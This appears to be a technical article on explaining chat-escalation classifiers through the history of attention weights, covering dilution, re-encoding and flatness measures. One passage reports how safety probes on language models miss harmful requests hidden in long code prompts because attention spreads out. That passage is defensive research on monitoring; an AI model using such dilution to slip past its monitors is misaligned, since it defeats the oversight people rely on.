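# Explaining sequence classifiers by how attention on each input changes as the sequence grows

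## A classifier that reads a sequence as it arrives

Many airlines have a chat assistant on their website that answers routine questions about bookings, refunds and baggage. If a chat gets stuck, the airline escalates it, which means transferring it from the assistant to a human agent. To decide when to escalate, the airline runs a classifier (a model that assigns labels) after every message from the user, and the classifier labels the chat "escalate" or "carry on". After an escalation, the user has to wait while the agent reads the chat, so it helps if the agent's screen marks the messages that led to the escalation.

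Freeman, Merriman and colleagues (2018), in *Paying Attention to Attention*, studied this problem using chats from two commercial airlines. Their classifier is a neural network that computes an attention weight for each message, which is the message's share in the mixture used to compute the label. Because the network computes the weights before the label, shading the messages by weight adds no delay. Freeman and colleagues contrast this with LIME, which explains a prediction by altering the input many times and fitting a simpler model to the results, and could delay the transfer. However, the weights are sometimes nearly equal at the moment of escalation, so the shading doesn't help the agent. They therefore highlighted messages by how the weights had changed earlier in the chat. The paper dates from August 2018. A patent on the method, Beaver, Freeman and colleagues (2021), *System and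 Method of Highlighting Influential Samples in Sequential Analysis*, was granted in June 2021, following a provisional application in February 2018.

Other companies face the same task. *Time to Transfer* (2020) sets it up for online shops, with a model that monitors the conversation and predicts chatbot failures, including the user's bad temper. Yarullin (2025), in *To escalate, or not to escalate, that is the question*, describes the version in Fin, Intercom's customer service assistant, where the classifier chooses between escalating, offering to escalate and letting the assistant answer. Fin also has to give a reason, so Intercom trained the same model to output one of eight categories of reason and cite whichever of the client's own escalation rules applied, rather than using attention weights. The airline's agent wants to be pointed to a message, which these outputs don't do.

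A sequence classifier is a model that assigns a label to an ordered series of inputs. In the airline case, each input is a turn, meaning one message from the user. The prefix is the part of the sequence that has arrived so far, so after the third message it is turns 1 to 3. The stopping point is the step at which the classifier makes the decision being explained, here the turn at which it outputs the label "escalate".

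### The hierarchical attention network

Freeman and colleagues took their classifier from *Hierarchical Attention Networks for Document Classification* (2016) by Yang, Yang and colleagues, who built it for documents such as restaurant reviews. The network is hierarchical because it first combines words into sentences and then sentences into a document. For a chat, turns replace sentences and the conversation replaces the document.

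The first stage turns each message into a vector (a list of numbers). Each word starts with its own vector, which has 200 numbers in the airline classifier, and a small network combines the word vectors of turn $i$ into one turn vector $x_i$. Since $x_i$ depends only on the words in that turn, later messages don't change it.

The second stage begins with an encoder, the part of the model that turns each input into a hidden state, a vector that also carries information about the input's surroundings. The encoder here is recurrent: it goes through the turns one at a time and carries a running summary along. It does this twice, once from the first turn to the last and once from the last to the first, and it joins the two results:

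$$h_i = [\overrightarrow{h}_i,\ \overleftarrow{h}_i]$$

Yang and colleagues built the running summary from units called GRUs, and Freeman and colleagues used the related LSTM units. Both have gates that control how much of the old summary carries over at each step. In the airline classifier, each direction supplies 50 numbers, so a hidden state has 100.

The forward half of $h_i$ depends only on turn $i$ and the turns before it. An encoder with only this half would be causal, so later turns would never change its hidden states. The backward half depends on turn $i$ and the turns after it. An encoder with both halves is bidirectional, so the hidden state of turn 1 changes when turn 2 arrives.

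Next, each turn gets an attention score. The network passes the hidden state through one small layer and compares the result with a vector $q$, the query (Yang and colleagues call it a context vector):

$$u_i = \tanh(W h_i + b), \qquad z_i = u_i^{\top} q$$

Training sets $W$, $b$ and $q$, which then stay fixed, so the query is the same for every chat and every prefix. Yang and colleagues suggest thinking of the word-level query as a fixed question, "what is the informative word". The turn-level query plays the same role for turns.

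The scores $z_i$ can be any numbers, positive or negative. To get shares out of them the network applies the softmax function, which takes the exponential of each score and divides it by the total:

$$a_i = \frac{\exp(z_i)}{\sum_{j} \exp(z_j)}$$

The results are the attention weights, which are all positive and sum to 1. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 give weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Adding the same amount to all three scores doesn't change the weights, because they depend only on the differences between scores.

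The last two steps produce the label. The network takes the weighted sum of the hidden states, which gives a single vector for the whole conversation, and a linear classifier with a softmax of its own turns that vector into a probability for each label:

$$v = \sum_i a_i h_i, \qquad p = \mathrm{softmax}(W_c v + b_c)$$

The weight $a_i$ multiplies the hidden state of turn $i$ in the sum, which is why people read it as the importance of that turn. But because of the two passes, $h_3$ also holds information about turns 2 and 4, so a high weight on turn 3 is a high weight on that mix rather than on the third message alone.

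The network can also do well with equal weights. If every number in the query were zero, all scores would be zero, all weights would be equal, and $v$ would be a plain average. Yang and colleagues tested a version that averages like this at both the word and sentence levels. On their six datasets of reviews and questions, it was 0.6 to 1.6 percentage points less accurate than the version with attention.

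This design is still used, now on top of language models. EleutherAI's *Attention Probes* describes small classifiers that take a language model's hidden states, score each one against a learned query, apply softmax and sum. They have the same parts as the turn-level stage above, except that the inputs are tokens (words or parts of words) and a probe can have several queries side by side.

### Running the network again for every turn

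Yang and colleagues designed their network for documents that are complete before classification starts. A chat is still going on at that point, so Freeman and colleagues ran the network on turn 1, then on turns 1 and 2, then on turns 1 to 3, until the label came out as "escalate". In this approach, called restart-incremental reading, the whole model runs from scratch on the longer prefix each time an input arrives. Kennington, Lison and Schlangen (2025), in *Prior Lessons of Incremental Dialogue and Robot Action Management*, contrast it with update-incremental models, which keep an internal state and adjust it. Given the sentence "the dog barks", a restart-incremental model receives "the", then "the dog", then "the dog barks", while an update-incremental model receives each word only once.

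Any model can run in the restart-incremental way with a wrapper that stores the inputs so far. As Madureira, Kahardipraja and Schlangen (2024) describe in *When Only Time Will Tell*, the underlying model receives a new sequence at each call, with no trace of earlier calls, while the user of the wrapper just adds one item at a time. Some such arrangement is hard to avoid for bidirectional encoders, because the backward pass starts from the newest input and has to begin again whenever another arrives. *Incremental Processing in the Age of Non-Incremental Encoders* (2020) examines how much performance bidirectional models lose when they have to work on growing prefixes. Fin's classifier also takes in the conversation history at every decision.

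The repeated runs add computation. Madureira, Kahardipraja and Schlangen (2023), in *The Road to Quality is Paved with Good Revisions*, calculate how much for a Transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, whose computation grows with the square of the input length. Restarting at each of $n$ tokens takes $1^2 + 2^2 + \dots + n^2$ units of computation. For 100 tokens, that is 338,350 units, against 10,000 for reading the finished text once. The airline classifier needs much less extra computation because its recurrent encoder takes one step per turn in each direction, it could reuse the turn vectors, and the chats are short. The median chat in Freeman and colleagues' data has 3 turns, and 95% have 8 or fewer. A chat of 8 turns needs 36 steps in each direction instead of 8.

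Some classifiers with the same attention step can skip the restart altogether. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, use attention probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Google's language model. The query is constant, and the hidden state of an old token doesn't change when a new one arrives. It is therefore enough to keep a running average and correct it:

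$$A_{n+1} = A_n + \beta_{n+1}\,(v_{n+1} - A_n)$$

Here $A_n$ is the probe's output after $n$ tokens, $v_{n+1}$ is the new token's value, and $\beta_{n+1}$ is the new token's attention weight when it arrives. For each query, the probe has to remember only the average and the logarithm of the softmax total. If the probe discards everything else about the earlier tokens, their attention weights are lost and can't be used to explain the output later. Storing one score per token would be enough to rebuild those weights for any prefix. A bidirectional classifier needs more storage because its old scores change at every restart.

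### The attention history as a triangle

Each run of the airline classifier produces one attention weight per turn in the prefix. One run gives one weight, the next gives two, the next three. Stacked up, they make a triangular table, the attention history. The layout comes from work on models that label every word of a sentence: Madureira and colleagues used such a triangle in 2023 for the labels that a model outputs at each prefix, and in 2024 they extended it to the model's internal states. (In a Transformer every token has its own set of attention weights over all the others, so the table needs a third dimension. With a single query, a flat triangle will do.)

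Here is an attention history for a three-turn chat. The messages come from an example by Freeman and colleagues, who show the weights only as shades of colour, so the numbers here are invented to fit the pattern they describe.

| Prefix | Turn 1: "Hi. I need help." | Turn 2: "Is somebody there?" | Turn 3: "Please help me" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn 1 | 1.00 | | |
| Turns 1–2 | 0.80 | 0.20 | |
| Turns 1–3 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

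Each row gives the attention weights over one prefix, and these weights sum to 1. The top row is always a single 1.00, whatever the user wrote, because the first prefix contains only one input.

Each column shows how one turn's weight changes over time. The weight of turn 1 falls from 1.00 to 0.80 to 0.34, partly because more turns share the same total and partly because the hidden states have changed. The top entry of each column, on the table's diagonal, is the turn's weight when it arrived. Madureira and colleagues compare later entries with several reference points. The distance from the diagonal is the total change since the turn arrived, the distance from the row above is the effect of the newest turn alone, and the distance from the last row is the change still to come.

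The last row is the final attention, the weights at the stopping point. When inputs are shaded by attention, this is usually the only row shown. In the example its weights are uniform, so the agent would see three messages in the same shade, although the two messages in the previous row had clearly different weights. Freeman and colleagues report this pattern for the chat, with distinct weights at turn 2 and uniform weights at turn 3, where the escalation happened. They also print a six-turn chat about an existing reservation, with the figure 0.33 beside every turn. Six equal softmax weights would be 0.17 each, so the printed figure is probably a colour intensity. Either way, all six turns look alike, and the agent still has to read the whole chat.

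Keeping the earlier rows takes almost no extra work. The classifier had to run at every turn anyway to decide whether to escalate, so it has already computed the full triangle by the stopping point. The operator only has to save each row before the next run replaces it. Freeman and colleagues use an entropy-based measure to check whether the last row is flat. If it is, they go back through the triangle and score each turn by three kinds of change.

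## Why the attention on one input changes when others arrive

In the three-turn chat, the weight of turn 1 falls from 1.00 to 0.80 to 0.34, although the message "Hi. I need help." stays the same throughout. To see what can move the weight, it helps to write down which prefix it belongs to. Let $h_i^{(t)}$, $z_i^{(t)}$ and $a_i^{(t)}$ be the hidden state, score and weight of turn $i$ when the prefix has $t$ turns. Then

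$$z_i^{(t)} = \tanh(W h_i^{(t)} + b)^{\top} q^{(t)}, \qquad a_i^{(t)} = \frac{\exp(z_i^{(t)})}{\sum_{j=1}^{t} \exp(z_j^{(t)})}$$

A new turn can change the weight on an earlier turn in three ways. First, it adds a term to the sum in the denominator, so the older turns get smaller shares (dilution). Second, in a bidirectional encoder, it changes the hidden state $h_i$ and therefore the score (re-encoding). Third, it can change the query $q$ in models that compute a new query at every step. The airline classifier has a fixed query, so only dilution and re-encoding affect it.

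When an agent sees that a turn has lost weight, the cause may be dilution, which has nothing to do with the turn itself. Dilution shrinks the weights of all the older turns in the same proportion, whatever the user wrote in them.

### What dilution does on its own

Suppose the encoder is causal and the query is fixed. Each turn then gets its score when it arrives and keeps it, so the score needs no superscript. Write $Z_t$ for the sum of the exponentials over the first $t$ turns. When the next turn arrives, the sum becomes $Z_{t+1} = Z_t + \exp(z_{t+1})$, and the weight of an older turn becomes

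$$a_i^{(t+1)} = \frac{\exp(z_i)}{Z_{t+1}} = a_i^{(t)} \cdot \frac{Z_t}{Z_{t+1}} = a_i^{(t)} \left(1 - a_{t+1}^{(t+1)}\right)$$

Adding a new input multiplies every older weight by the same factor, 1 minus the new input's weight. Kramár and colleagues also derive this factor, as a step towards the running average that lets their probes need little computation.

For example, let the exponentials of the first two scores be 4 and 1, which gives weights of 0.80 and 0.20. If the third turn arrives with an exponential of 5, the total goes from 5 to 10. The newcomer gets half, and the older weights halve:

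| Prefix | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn 1 | 1.00 | | |
| Turns 1–2 | 0.80 | 0.20 | |
| Turns 1–3 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 |

Turn 1 still has four times the weight of turn 2. A different third message would change the shrink factor but not this ratio, so dilution by a third message could never produce the row of 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33 in the earlier example.

The calculation also works backwards. To get the second row from the third, drop the newcomer's 0.50 and divide the remaining 0.40 and 0.10 by their sum, which gives 0.80 and 0.20 again. In general, for any earlier prefix of $s$ turns,

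$$a_i^{(s)} = \frac{a_i^{(t)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{s} a_j^{(t)}}, \qquad i \le s \le t$$

So each earlier row is the last row cut short and renormalised. Anyone who has the last row can rebuild the whole triangle, so saving the earlier rows adds no information.

This means the 2018 method can't recover information for such models. If the final attention is flat, every weight in the last row is $1/t$, and the formula gives $1/s$ for every weight in row $s$, so the attention was flat at every earlier step too. Nearly flat attention was also nearly flat earlier, because the ratio between two turns' weights never changes. If no turn at the stopping point has more than 1.1 times the weight of another, then no turn ever did. The history can only help if the scores changed, which requires re-encoding or a changing query.

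The history can still look informative when it isn't. If three turns have equal scores, the weight of turn 1 falls from 1.00 to 0.50 to 0.33 as the others arrive, the weight of turn 2 falls from 0.50 to 0.33, and the weight of turn 3 stays at 0.33. If an operator shaded each turn by how far its weight had moved, the values would be 0.67, 0.17 and 0. The agent would see three different shades that reflect only the order of arrival.

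The airline classifier isn't in this position. Freeman and colleagues measure flatness by comparing the number of turns with the perplexity of the weights, which is an effective number of turns. Three equal weights have a perplexity of 3, and if one turn has nearly all the weight the perplexity is close to 1. The gap between the two numbers is zero for flat weights. With a causal encoder and a fixed query, this gap can never shrink. If the old weights have perplexity $P$ and the newcomer takes a share $b$, the logarithm of the new perplexity is

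$$-b \ln b - (1-b)\ln(1-b) + (1-b)\ln P$$

This expression is largest at $b = 1/(P+1)$, where it equals $\ln(P+1)$. A new turn therefore raises the effective number of turns by at most 1, while the actual number rises by exactly 1, so dilution alone cannot make non-uniform weights uniform. Freeman and colleagues counted 259 cases in which weights became uniform after a turn was added, so re-encoding must have changed the scores.

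### Probes with a fixed query

Causal encoders with fixed queries are common today, because many probes on language models have this form. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, trained small classifiers to detect conversations in which a mistake could do significant harm, such as requests for medical advice. The probes take their input from layer 31 of the 80 layers of Llama-3.3-70B, a causal language model. If the rows of the matrix $A$ are the hidden states of the tokens, the attention probe computes

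$$f(A) = \mathrm{softmax}(A\theta_q)^{\top} A\theta_v$$

The query vector $\theta_q$ stays fixed after training. The other vector, $\theta_v$, gives each token a value for how high the stakes are. In one of their examples, "money" and "launder" have high values and high attention scores, and the probe labels the text high-stakes. In another, "jammer" has a high value, but "research" and "purposes" have low values and get more attention, so the probe labels the text low-stakes.

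McKenzie and colleagues show these scores by colouring the tokens. Because the language model is causal and the query is fixed, a token's score stays the same as later tokens arrive. Readers can therefore see the scores for any prefix by covering the rest of the coloured text. Rerunning the probe after each token and saving the weights would add no information.

The same is true of the probes in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), which also pool hidden states with a softmax and one trained query. If a probe has several queries, as some of Kramár and colleagues' do, the result holds for each query separately but not for the weights averaged over the queries. A new input can take a large share of the attention under one query and a small share under another. The older weights then shrink by different factors under different queries, so the order of their averages can change.

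The result would also fail with a different way of turning scores into weights. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues, 2025) compares softmax with entmax, which gives exactly zero weight to inputs whose scores fall below a threshold. Softmax always reduces the weights on older inputs when a new one arrives, because the exponential of a finite score is positive, whereas entmax leaves them unchanged if the new input's score is low enough. But a new input with a high score can raise entmax's threshold and reduce an older input's weight to zero, and the last row then no longer shows how that older input compared with the others before.

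### Why attention spreads out in long sequences

Each newcomer takes a share, so in a long enough sequence every share becomes small. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, prove this for any scores that stay between two fixed bounds $m$ and $M$. The proof takes one line. The numerator of a weight is at most $\exp(M)$, and each of the $n$ terms in the denominator is at least $\exp(m)$. Swapping the bounds gives the lower limit:

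$$\frac{1}{n}\, e^{-(M-m)} \;\le\; a_i \;\le\; \frac{1}{n}\, e^{M-m}$$

So every weight falls in proportion to $1/n$, up to a constant factor that depends on the spread $M-m$. The lemma still applies when re-encoding or a new query changes the scores and moves weight from one input to another. As long as the scores stay within the bounds, no input can keep a constant share of the attention as the sequence grows.

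Veličković and colleagues extend the lemma to Transformers. With a finite vocabulary, the scores in every attention layer are bounded, so a layer that attends to the whole sequence must eventually spread out its weight as the sequence grows. They trained a model with one attention step to find the largest item in sets of up to 16. At those sizes, it concentrated its weight on the largest item. As they repeatedly doubled the set size, the weight spread over more items.

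How soon this matters depends on the spread. Veličković and colleagues measured it in Google's Gemma 2B model on a file of about 4,000 tokens, and the average over the attention heads was 5.69. (A head is one of the attention steps that a Transformer runs in parallel.) The most weight one input can get is

$$\frac{e^{\delta}}{e^{\delta} + n - 1}$$

where $\delta$ is the spread and the other $n-1$ inputs all have the lowest score. With a spread of 5.69 and 4,000 tokens, that is about 0.07.

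The lemma applies to the airline classifier too. The outputs of tanh lie between −1 and 1, so a score can't exceed the sum of the absolute values in the query, whatever the user writes. But the chats are too short for this to matter much. With a spread of 3 between scores, one turn could still have a weight of 0.91 in a three-turn chat and 0.74 in an eight-turn chat. If the weights in a three-turn chat are flat, it is because the scores are close together, and the length of the chat has little effect.

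Attention can also spread out without the weights becoming equal. Vasylenko and colleagues define dispersion using the entropy of the attention weights, divided by the highest entropy possible for that number of inputs. They show that this fraction approaches 1 under softmax as the sequence grows. Suppose half of the inputs always have four times the weight of the other half. The fraction is 0.72 with two inputs and 0.97 with 1,000. By this measure the attention has become almost uniform, although the four-to-one ratio hasn't changed.

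A classifier can mislabel a sequence when the input that matters gets only a small share of the attention. Kramár and colleagues trained an attention probe on short prompts and tested it on attacks hidden in long stretches of code. It missed 10% of the short attacks and 88% of the long ones. They also tried a probe called MultiMax, which uses the highest-scoring token instead of a weighted average, so that the rest of the prompt doesn't dilute a short harmful passage. This probe missed 0.4% of the long attacks but raised false alarms on 7.8% of the harmless long prompts, where the attention probe had raised none. When the attention probe was trained on long prompts, it missed 1.3% of the long attacks and raised false alarms on 1.2% of the harmless long prompts. It still used the same softmax, so it had probably learned larger gaps between its attention scores.

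Several later papers look for ways to keep attention concentrated. Hayase and Karakida (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention*, study multiplying all scores by a factor that grows with the length $n$. Earlier analyses proposed different factors, from $(\log n)^{1/2}$ to $(\log n)^2$. Hayase and Karakida show that the right factor depends on how many competitors have scores close to the highest. If the factor grows too slowly, the top inputs stay mixed together, and if it grows too fast, almost all the weight goes to very few inputs. Horbatko (2026), in *Sessa*, uses "dilution" for the case where many scores are nearly tied, and proposes a model that attends repeatedly through a feedback loop.

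Measuring dilution in a real language model takes care because other things change along with the length. *Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures* (2026) limits these changes by adding text only at the beginning. Each of 100 passages keeps the same final 8,000 or so tokens at every length, and the last 16 tokens always supply the queries. The paper then compares the entropy of the attention at each length with that of the same passage at the shortest length. The wording of the final tokens stays fixed, but their hidden states in the deeper layers can still change, because later tokens in a causal model can attend to the added text.

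### Later inputs change the encoding of earlier ones

In the airline classifier, re-encoding happens through the backward half of each hidden state, which changes at every restart.

The three-turn chat shows how re-encoding can change the weights. Turn 3 ends up with 0.33, so dilution alone would multiply the older weights by 0.67, lowering them from 0.80 and 0.20 to about 0.54 and 0.13. The actual weights are 0.34 and 0.33, so re-encoding has moved about 0.20 from turn 1 to turn 2. Dilution can only lower the older weights, so any increase in turn 2's weight must come from re-encoding. Freeman and colleagues give a similar example, in which the arrival of turn 6 in a chat makes the weight of turn 3 jump.

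In 2024, Madureira and colleagues measured how far hidden states move in this way. They fed sentences one token at a time to BERT, a bidirectional Transformer, restarting it at each step. They took the cosine distance between a token's last-layer state before and after a restart, which is 0 if the two states point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles. The table gives the averages for the control sentences, which contain no misleading passages. The first two types are controls for sentences that readers are likely to misparse at first, and the third is a control for pairs of nouns.

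| Newly arrived token | Controls for reduced relative clauses | Controls for sentential complements | Controls for noun pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st after the measured token | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| 2nd | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| 3rd | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| 4th | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.13 |

The next token has by far the largest effect. In the first two columns, the effect then fades to 0.02 or 0.03 by the seventh token. So states change considerably even when there is nothing to reinterpret, mostly right after the token arrives.

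The same experiments also covered sentences that do require reinterpretation. When "service" follows "This is the public", "public" changes from a noun in its own right to a description of the service. In such cases the second noun moved the state of the first by almost 0.41 on average, compared with the usual 0.34 for a next token, so most of the movement is what any new token would cause. The difference is clearer for words further back. In "The professor noticed the grant gained more attention", a reader first takes the grant to be what the professor noticed, until "gained" shows that it is the subject of a new clause. When the word after "gained" arrived, the state of the first verb in such sentences moved by 0.15, about three times the usual amount at that distance.

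This suggests that, in a chat, a late change in the attention on a turn is better evidence than a change one step after the turn arrived. This is tentative because the experiments used words in single sentences and a different kind of encoder.

Madureira and colleagues also studied attention in parsers that link each word to the word it depends on. They compared each word's attention distribution before and after each restart, and checked whether large shifts coincided with changes in the parser's output. The correlation was between 0.78 and 1.00 for the links and between 0.23 and 0.86 for their labels. The correlations for the links are high partly because these parsers derive the links directly from the attention distributions. In the airline classifier, by contrast, the attention weights only mix the hidden states, and another layer turns the mixture into a label.

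Some of the movement may also come from giving the models unfamiliar input, since BERT learned from full sentences rather than prefixes. *Incremental Processing in the Age of Non-Incremental Encoders* found that working on prefixes hurts BERT's performance more than that of recurrent models, and that training on sentences cut off at random points helps. The samples for the two misparsed sentence types were also small, with 24 sentences each, and Madureira and colleagues report large variation between sentences in some cases.

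A hidden state can change without changing the attention. The network scores a state by comparing it with the query, so the state can move a long way in directions that don't affect the score. A change of 0.4 in cosine distance may leave the weights as they were, even though a smaller change in another direction could reverse their order.

### When every position has its own query

In a Transformer's attention layers, the query comes from the sequence itself. Each token has a query vector, which the layer compares with the key vector of every token that token can attend to. As Veličković and colleagues describe, a BERT-style model lets each token attend to the whole sequence, while a GPT-style model lets it attend only to itself and earlier tokens. In a GPT-style model, the keys of earlier tokens stay the same as the sequence grows, but the newest token has a new query, so the scores can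 change completely.

Suppose the first two tokens have the keys $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. If the second token's query is $(2,0)$, the scores are 2 and 0, and the weights are 0.88 and 0.12. Now a third token arrives with the key $(1,0)$ and the query $(0,2)$. The scores are 0, 2 and 0, and the weights are 0.11, 0.79 and 0.11. The second token now has most of the attention, although nothing about the first two tokens has changed. The last row of weights doesn't determine the earlier ones, so the history contains extra information here. During text generation, for example, a model can stop attending to a token and return to it many steps later.

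A change in attention caused by a new query means something different from one caused by re-encoding. If an old turn gains weight in the airline classifier, the network has re-encoded that turn and scored it with the same query as before. If an old token gains weight in a GPT-style model, its encoding is the same but the query is new, so the change may reflect the newest token more than the old one.

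Many models also make the scores depend on position, which can have the same effect as changing the query. Vasylenko and colleagues discuss two common methods, ALiBi and RoPE. ALiBi lowers each score in proportion to the distance between the two tokens. When the sequence grows by one token, all older scores fall by the same amount, so the ratios between their weights stay the same. RoPE rotates the queries and keys by angles that depend on their positions. Its effect on a score depends on the vectors as well as the distance, so it can change the ratios even if the query is otherwise the same.

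### Measuring the change in weights, scores or ratios

The measured change in attention on a turn depends on whether we compare raw weights or raw scores between rows. Dilution changes the raw weights at every step, because each new turn adds a term to the softmax denominator. That term doesn't affect the raw scores, which are computed before the softmax. Freeman and colleagues use raw scores for two of their three kinds of change, and count a change when a score moves by more than a set threshold.

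Raw scores have a different weakness. They can all shift by the same constant without changing the weights, which depend only on the differences between scores. *Transformer Normalisation Layers and the Independence of Semantic Subspaces* (2024) states this as a theorem. Such shifts occur in practice because some Transformers add a trained bias vector to every key. *Role of Bias Terms in Dot-Product Attention* (2023) shows that this bias adds the same amount to all the scores of a given query, so it has no effect on the output. *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* (2026) reaches the same conclusion and points out that such models never need the bias. But the amount differs from query to query, so someone comparing raw scores between two steps could see all of them jump while the weights stay the same.

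The airline classifier has no key bias of this kind, but its label depends on the scores only through the softmax, so training doesn't penalize shifts in their overall level. If a new turn raised every old score by about the same amount, each old turn could count as changed without any effect on the decision.

The log-ratio between two turns avoids both problems. It is the logarithm of one weight divided by the other, and it equals the difference between their scores:

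$$\ln \frac{a_i}{a_j} = z_i - z_j$$

Dilution cancels because it shrinks both weights by the same factor, and a constant cancels in the subtraction. The next table compares the three measures. In each case, the first two turns start with scores of 1.39 and 0, which give weights of 0.80 and 0.20, and then turn 3 arrives.

| When turn 3 arrives | New weights | Change in weight of turn 1 | Change in score of turn 1 | Change in log-ratio of turns 1 and 2 |
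|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dilution only | 0.40, 0.10, 0.50 | −0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| Dilution, and all scores are 1 higher | 0.40, 0.10, 0.50 | −0.40 | +1.00 | 0 |
| Re-encoding brings the score of turn 1 down to 0.03 | 0.34, 0.33, 0.33 | −0.46 | −1.36 | −1.36 |

The raw weight of turn 1 changes by similar amounts in all three cases, but the first two turns change relative to each other only in the last. The raw score changes in the second case, where the only effect is dilution. Only the log-ratio distinguishes the last case from the other two.

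The log-ratio describes a pair of turns, so it doesn't directly give one number per turn for the shading, and it can't show which of the two has changed. One way around this is to subtract the average score of the older turns from each of their scores, before and after the new turn arrives. In the last case of the table, this gives a change of −0.68 for turn 1 and +0.68 for turn 2. The average has to cover the same turns both times, or the new turn's score would shift it.

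Log-ratios also exaggerate changes among turns with very little weight. If one weight stays at 0.001 while another falls from 0.001 to 0.0001, the log-ratio changes as much as it would for a fall from 0.80 to 0.08 against a steady weight, but the effect on the mixture is tiny. To avoid this, the operator could remove the new turn from the new row, renormalise the remaining weights and compare them with the old row. With a causal encoder and a fixed query, the two rows always match. In the three-turn chat, the weights on turns 1 and 2 go from 0.80 and 0.20 to 0.51 and 0.49 after renormalising, so 0.29 of the weight has moved from turn 1 to turn 2.

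## When final attention is flat, and what that means

Freeman and colleagues go back to the earlier rows of the attention history only if the last one is flat. Their measure of flatness starts from entropy, which is higher the more widely the weights are spread:

$$H(a) = \sum_i a_i \log_2 \frac{1}{a_i}$$

Entropy is 0 if one turn has all the weight. It is highest when all $N$ turns have equal weights, where it equals $\log_2 N$. Raising 2 to the power of the entropy gives the perplexity, or effective number of turns, and the flatness measure is the gap between $N$ and this number:

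$$\alpha = N - 2^{H(a)}$$

Since $\alpha$ is 0 for equal weights and at most $N-1$, a low value means flat attention.

With weights of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, each small weight adds 0.46 to the entropy and the large one adds 0.44, for a total of 1.37. The perplexity is $2^{1.37}$, or about 2.59, so $\alpha$ is about 0.41. In the three-turn chat that begins "Hi. I need help.", $\alpha$ falls from 0.35 after turn 2 to below 0.001 at the escalation.

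### Choosing a cut-off

Weights are hardly ever exactly equal, so Freeman and colleagues count them as flat when $\alpha$ is at or below a cut-off. They tried several cut-offs and looked at 100 randomly chosen chats for each. A cut-off of 0.5 was too high, because it would count 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6 as flat although the third turn has three times the weight of each of the others. They settled on 0.18 because weights below that value looked flat 90% of the time. According to the patent by Beaver and colleagues, three reviewers made these judgements, using escalated chats.

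The 90% figure covers only one kind of error. Few chats below the cut-off have visibly different weights, but many chats above it may also look flat to an agent. In those chats the screen would show the ordinary shading, which wouldn't help the agent.

Of the 1,268 escalated chats in the airline data, 20% count as flat at a cut-off of 0.5, and 138 (10.9%) at a cut-off of 0.18. Freeman and colleagues cite a company whose assistant escalates 1,100 chats a day. If 10.9% of those were also flat, about 120 a day would reach an agent with no useful shading.

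A single-turn chat always has an $\alpha$ of 0 because its only weight is 1. At least a quarter of the chats in the data have one turn, yet only 10.9% of escalated chats count as flat. So either escalated chats tend to be longer, or the count leaves out single-turn chats.

### The same pattern at different lengths

A fixed cut-off on $\alpha$ treats short and long chats differently. Suppose one turn has twice the weight of each of the others. The table gives $\alpha$ for this pattern at several lengths, along with two measures that correct for length.

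| Turns | Largest weight | Each other weight | $\alpha$ | Perplexity divided by $N$ | Entropy divided by $\log_2 N$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| 6 | 0.29 | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| 8 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.28 | 0.96 | 0.98 |

With a cut-off of 0.18, the pattern counts as flat in chats of two or three turns but not in longer ones. In a two-turn chat, even weights of 0.70 and 0.30 count as flat because their $\alpha$ of 0.16 is below the cut-off, although most people would see two different shades.

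The length effect can also look like a change in attention. Suppose three turns have weights in the ratio 2:1:1 and a fourth arrives with the same score as the two lighter ones. The older scores stay the same, but $\alpha$ goes from 0.17 to 0.21, and the chat switches from flat to not flat only because the new turn dilutes the weights.

Dividing the perplexity by $N$ removes most of this effect. The resulting fraction is 1 for equal weights and stays between 0.94 and 0.96 throughout the table. It doesn't change when a pattern of weights repeats. If half the turns have four times the weight of the other half, the fraction is 0.82 whether there are two turns or 1,000, while $\alpha$ grows from 0.35 to about 175. The old cut-off of 0.18 corresponds to a fraction of 0.94 for three-turn chats, the median length in the airline data. Using a cut-off of 0.94 at every length would count every row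 of the table as flat, but not the two-turn chat with weights of 0.70 and 0.30, whose fraction is 0.92. It would take a new check by eye to tell whether 0.94 also matches what agents see at other lengths.

Entropy divided by $\log N$ is the more common correction. Raw entropy grows with the number of tokens a model can attend to, so *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses this correction to study how language models learn to reason. The paper also ranks tokens only against others in the same response, so it never compares entropies between short and long texts. In the table, entropy divided by $\log N$ drifts towards 1 as the chat gets longer, so it is less suitable for a fixed cut-off on short chats.

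Normalized entropy distinguishes degrees of concentration in long sequences better than perplexity divided by $n$ does. If $k$ of $n$ inputs share all the weight equally, normalized entropy is $\log k / \log n$, as Vasylenko and colleagues note. For 1,000 inputs, that gives 0.33 if 10 share the weight and 0.67 if 100 do. Perplexity divided by $n$ gives 0.01 and 0.10, both close to the bottom of its scale.

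A third option is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the weights and equal weights, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. It equals $-\log(\text{perplexity}/N)$, so it gives the same information as perplexity divided by $N$. *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals* (2026) uses it to compare correct and incorrect answers from language models. The difference between the two groups is largest in the middle layers and spread over many attention heads.

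### Why the weights come out flat

The simplest reason for flat final attention is that the turns matter equally. If a user types "check refund status" three times, no one message is much more useful to the network than the others.

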